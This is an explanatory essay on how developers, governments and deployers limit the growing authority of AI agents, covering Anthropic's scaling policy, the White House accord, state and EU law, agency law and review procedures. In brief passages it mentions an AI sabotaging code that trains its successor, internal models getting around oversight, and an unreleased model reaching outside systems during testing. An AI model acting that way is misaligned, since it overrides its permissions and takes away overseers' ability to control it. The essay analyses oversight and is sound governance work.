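Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the scaling policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose similar risks.

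The original policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

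Anthropic still commits to delay only when it has, or is about to develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Since leading developers are often only months apart, the second condition will rarely hold. Anthropic (2026) adds in a version log that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but it would have that freedom without a policy.

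The argument about rivals is a reasonable objection to an unconditional pause, but a weaker one to limiting what Claude may do inside Anthropic. If Claude can't change the code that trains its successor without a person's approval, the risk of sabotage at Anthropic falls whatever OpenAI does. Competition still matters here because the limit would slow Anthropic somewhat.

### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

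Another threshold in the policy concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would meet it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it were to "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, if normal progress multiplies a measure of capability by 9 in a year, doubling the rate means multiplying it by 81, which is two years' progress in one.

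*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American securities regulators on 10 November that it had met the second condition, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it has observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it didn't consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the one to regulators was about the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

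The judgement was already close in the summer. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the policy's example, that would multiply capability by about 76 in a year, compared with 81 for a factor of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

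Meeting the threshold brings more monitoring. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work, use AI to search them for worrying behavior by people or AI systems, and publish the results subject to outside review. It doesn't promise to take any permission away from its agents. Restricting and compartmentalising their work is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Zinner says the company is still evaluating what the determination implies.

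Anthropic has also acknowledged that it once noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Any review that waits for measured effects has this weakness. A deployer can avoid it by reviewing permissions instead, because it knows when it grants them.

### Trust, safety cases and outside evaluators

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. It considers irrevocable grants of high-stakes power a much bigger step that calls for extreme caution.

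Trust in Claude's values and behavior is a better reason to widen its authority than its economic usefulness, but the constitution doesn't set a test for when trust has grown enough. After a profitable year, staff may find it easy to treat Claude's profit as evidence of trustworthiness. The warning about irrevocable power also offers little protection against a grant of authority that someone could formally revoke but that the company has come to depend on.

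In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases, which California already requires for driverless cars. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) specifies that a safety case covers a system "in a given context", so safety cases could help limit an agent's authority. An argument that the purchasing agent is safe when it drafts orders doesn't show that it is safe when it sends them, so a wider permission should require a new argument. That will happen only if the safety case lists the permissions it assumes and someone compares that list with the agent's current permissions.

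The same month, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2026), called for mandatory national safety rules based on capability, which would be a big change from voluntary ones. But if only capability triggers the mandatory rules, they won't apply when a deployer removes the approval step from an agent whose model hasn't changed.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Anthropic has begun working with them (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Evaluators with an employee's access could notice an agent's permissions spreading from one team to another, which an outsider testing only the finished model would not see. But they can't stop the spread, and they may not be able to tell the public about it. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing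 forecasts about future models, which are the kind of evidence behind the November determination.

Amodei now wants legislation to go further. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei proposes that companies assess risks before they train a frontier model or deploy it internally, and that regulators be able to block either step. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes his proposal for a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Of all the proposals, this is the closest to a fixed ceiling, because the wait would apply however useful the model was. But it would last only a few months, and some safety experts argue that the plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for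 humans to control.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was ahead commercially when he called for a slower race. Rules that hold every company in place can benefit the one in the lead. A waiting period may still be worthwhile, but this is a good reason to have someone else set it.

### The White House accord

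In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers:

1. Controls during training and deployment, including controls that stop models from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
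3. An outside auditor that checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that reads the audits and enforces repairs.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". But CNA reports that the companies aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027 and have committed to minimum standards for internal controls by the same date.

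These layers separate the people who run the controls from the people who check them, which is more than many deployers do. But the controls are meant to detect models that exceed their authority. If a company gives an agent access to another system and the agent uses it, the access is intended, and the auditor may have nothing to report. The accord would better address growing authority if auditors also compared each agent's permissions with those it had a year earlier.

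A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an investigation into several AI companies, can act against deceptive business practices. It might have a case against a company that falsely told customers it followed the accord. The companies could reduce that risk by keeping their public promises vague, but this would also make the promises less useful.

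The government may yet ask for more. A new federal task force, announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

### State laws on developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

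Both laws let the state enforce a company's own safety framework, so how much they limit the company depends on what it writes there. Anthropic handles these requirements in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic's most detailed promises about its own use of Claude are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the law doesn't enforce.

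OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to California and EU law, covers the models OpenAI has released and some it uses only internally. For the internal models, the concern is that a model might get around oversight. This internal coverage addresses agents that break their limits, but not staff who repeatedly raise those limits.

Federal law could replace these state laws. Calvin also criticises a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, because it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a company's systems. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, reports that Amodei has since opposed a broad override of state laws.

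### Would a wider permission count as a "substantial modification" in Europe?

The EU AI Act has the most detailed legal test for changes to an AI system, but most of that test applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help run critical infrastructure. An agent that orders bolts for a manufacturer isn't on the list, so the company could raise the agent's spending limit from $500 to $5 million without triggering the Act's human oversight duty.

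Suppose the manufacturer also has an agent that ranks job applicants. The Act requires the agent's provider, usually the company that developed it, to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), override its output and stop it. The manufacturer, as deployer, must assign oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority.

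Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses, the provider does this check itself. A later change counts as a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

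If the provider assessed the agent as a tool that recommends applicants to a recruiter, and the manufacturer then lets it reject applicants on its own, the change probably qualifies, because the provider hadn't planned for it and it removes the step where a person could override the agent. The manufacturer would then take on the legal duties of a provider, including a new assessment. Letting the agent rank 500 applicants a week instead of 50 probably wouldn't qualify, even though it leaves the recruiter a tenth of the time for each applicant.

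Like California's rule on robotaxi speeds, the test measures change from what was originally assessed, so small steps can add up to a substantial modification. But a manufacturer that sees each step as minor may never make this comparison. A provider can also describe the intended use so broadly at the start that later permissions count as planned.

A deployer can bring an ordinary agent under the Act by using it for a new task. If the manufacturer let its purchasing agent evaluate the performance of the human buyers, that use would be high-risk, and the manufacturer would become the agent's provider.

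In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. A deployer could widen a high-risk agent's permissions many times before the duties apply.

### Rules that reach deployers

Developers can also impose conditions on their customers. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that Anthropic's revised usage policy requires a person who can review and change Claude's recommendations in high-risk health, legal and financial uses. For some autonomous actions, a qualified human must be able to observe and stop the agent. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing the rules for autonomous actions as controls on physical actions, and says the policy took effect on 12 November.

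Such terms apply to deployers in every country where Anthropic sells its models, and Anthropic can enforce them by cutting off a customer. But Anthropic can't easily tell whether the reviewer reads anything, and it earns more when customers delegate more. Buying bolts also isn't obviously a high-risk financial use.

In January 2026, Singapore's government published a framework for agentic AI that suits deployers better than most such frameworks. It advises them to limit an agent's tools and data before deployment, name the people accountable for it, and require human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns about automation bias and recommends checking whether human oversight still works. A manufacturer that followed this advice would already do much of what the evidence on fatigue supports. But the framework is voluntary, and it leaves each deployer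 to decide when an agent's permissions have become too broad.

American work on standards for agents is at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and also sought comments on how organisations should identify agents and authorise what they do. Its standards are normally voluntary, though customers and insurers can require companies to follow them. A standard way to identify agents would help companies limit agents' authority, because a company can't add up an agent's permissions if the agent appears in its records under three employees' logins.

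### What agency law adds

Under the standard American definition, which Desai and Riedl (2026) quote in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, a legal agency relationship exists when one person agrees that another may affect her legal relations with outsiders, subject to her right of control. American common law treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as a legal agent. The law's rules on authority therefore apply to an AI agent only by analogy, but they address the same problem of limiting what an agent may do for someone else.

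Under one such rule, authority can grow without anyone deciding to expand it. Suppose a human buyer with permission to order bolts starts ordering gloves too, and the company pays the invoices for six months without objecting. She can reasonably conclude that she now has permission to buy gloves. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a supplier can also rely on how the company has behaved. If the manufacturer pays for everything its AI agent orders, a supplier might argue that it could rely on those payments, whatever the agent's written limit.

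Apparent authority can also continue after a company withdraws the agent's actual authority. A supplier that has taken $4,000 orders from the agent for a year may be entitled to assume the agent can still place them until someone tells it otherwise. When the manufacturer cuts the limit back to $500, it should therefore tell its suppliers as well as change the setting.

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law to show how much an ordinary instruction leaves open. In his example, a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months. The instruction doesn't settle which websites the agent may use, when it must report back, or whether it may hire other agents. Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people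 can't interpret. He concludes that governing them will require new legal and technical infrastructure.

Desai and Riedl are more optimistic. They argue that because an AI agent is software, it doesn't have to be influenced with rewards and penalties as a person would. They would use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and let engineers prevent them, partly through APIs, the interfaces programs use to make requests of each other. If a supplier's API accepts only orders under $500 from the agent's account, a $5,000 order fails, which a contract with a human buyer could not ensure.

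They are right about agents that can act only through such interfaces, but many agents can act in other ways. Kolt describes OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which used websites by typing, clicking and scrolling like a person. An API also enforces whatever limit people choose, so it can't prevent them from raising it too often.

Desai and Riedl find that current engineering has no equivalent of a human agent's duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest. They propose that developers train models to follow these duties. As an agent's authority grows, loyalty would include telling the principal when a narrower permission would be enough. Desai and Riedl also suggest having an agent explain an action before taking it, so that the user can prevent a mistake. That could help with unusual actions, but people would probably stop reading the explanations if one came with every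 order.

### Four ways to review a growing grant

Outside rules leave most decisions about limiting an agent's authority to deployers, so the manufacturer needs its own procedures. It could consider expiry dates on permissions, reviews of the agent's total authority, independent sign-off and incident reporting.

An expiry date is stronger than a scheduled review because the permission lapses if nobody renews it. But if the manufacturer has 60 agent permissions and each renewal takes half an hour, renewing them all yearly takes 30 hours a year, and renewing them monthly takes 360. It would make sense to renew permissions that could cause large or irreversible losses every quarter and the rest once a year.

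A review of total authority covers how an agent's permissions combine. Twelve permissions form 66 pairs, and adding a thirteenth creates 12 more. Someone who considers only the new permission may miss a risky pair, such as access to both confidential prices and suppliers' inboxes. The reviewer can keep one list of what each agent can read, spend, change and send, and ask how much harm the worst combination could do, without studying every pair. This review is probably the most valuable of the four, since hardly any existing rule requires it.

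Independent sign-off means that someone who doesn't benefit from a wider permission approves it. Anthropic's criteria for its outside reviewers are a good model. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and their organisation shouldn't depend entirely on companies like it for income. The manufacturer could apply the same idea by not tying the approver's bonus to purchasing costs. An independent reviewer also needs enough information, as METR's difficulty with the redactions shows, and the power to say no, which the embedded evaluators lack.

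Incident reports can lead a company to reverse a grant of authority, as well as inform the next one. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened permissions and network access across its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during testing. State laws won't make the manufacturer reduce its agent's authority after a mistaken $5,000 order, or bring the order to a California regulator's attention, because they apply to developers and focus on catastrophic risks. The manufacturer could adopt its own rule that any order outside the mandate, even one caught in time, returns the agent to its previous limit until finance has investigated.

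Staff will report fewer incidents if reporting gets them into trouble or slows down their work. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously. They can also choose who receives the report, and at least one of the recipients doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy. A small manufacturer may need only a second person to whom staff can report incidents.

### Do mandatory approvals add cost without safety?

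The evidence on approval fatigue largely supports Anthropic's objection that requiring approval of every action adds friction without necessarily adding safety. A law that required more approvals would probably lead people to give more of them carelessly. It could also give a company a defence, since a manager would have approved every bad order.

This objection is strong against approving individual actions but much weaker against approving changes in authority, which are far rarer. At fifty orders a day, the purchasing manager makes about 12,500 approvals in a 250-day year, which take about 500 hours and cost $25,000. Four ten-hour reviews of the agent's authority would cost $2,000. They would pay for themselves if together they had a one-in-ten chance each year of preventing a $20,000 loss.

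Supporters of lighter rules can reply that these reviews may also become a formality. Anthropic's policy provides for a roughly annual outside check of whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good. A manufacturer could likewise hold four review meetings a year and approve everything. There seems to be no study comparing companies that review their agents' total authority with companies that don't, so the one-in-ten chance is only an assumption.

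Small companies would also find a mandatory review harder to afford. A workshop whose agent can spend $200 a month doesn't need an independent committee. A law could exempt it by requiring review only when the total an agent can spend or commit, across all its accounts and subagents, exceeds a set amount. Companies would then have a reason to keep grants small, and they would have to calculate the total to know whether the law applied to them.
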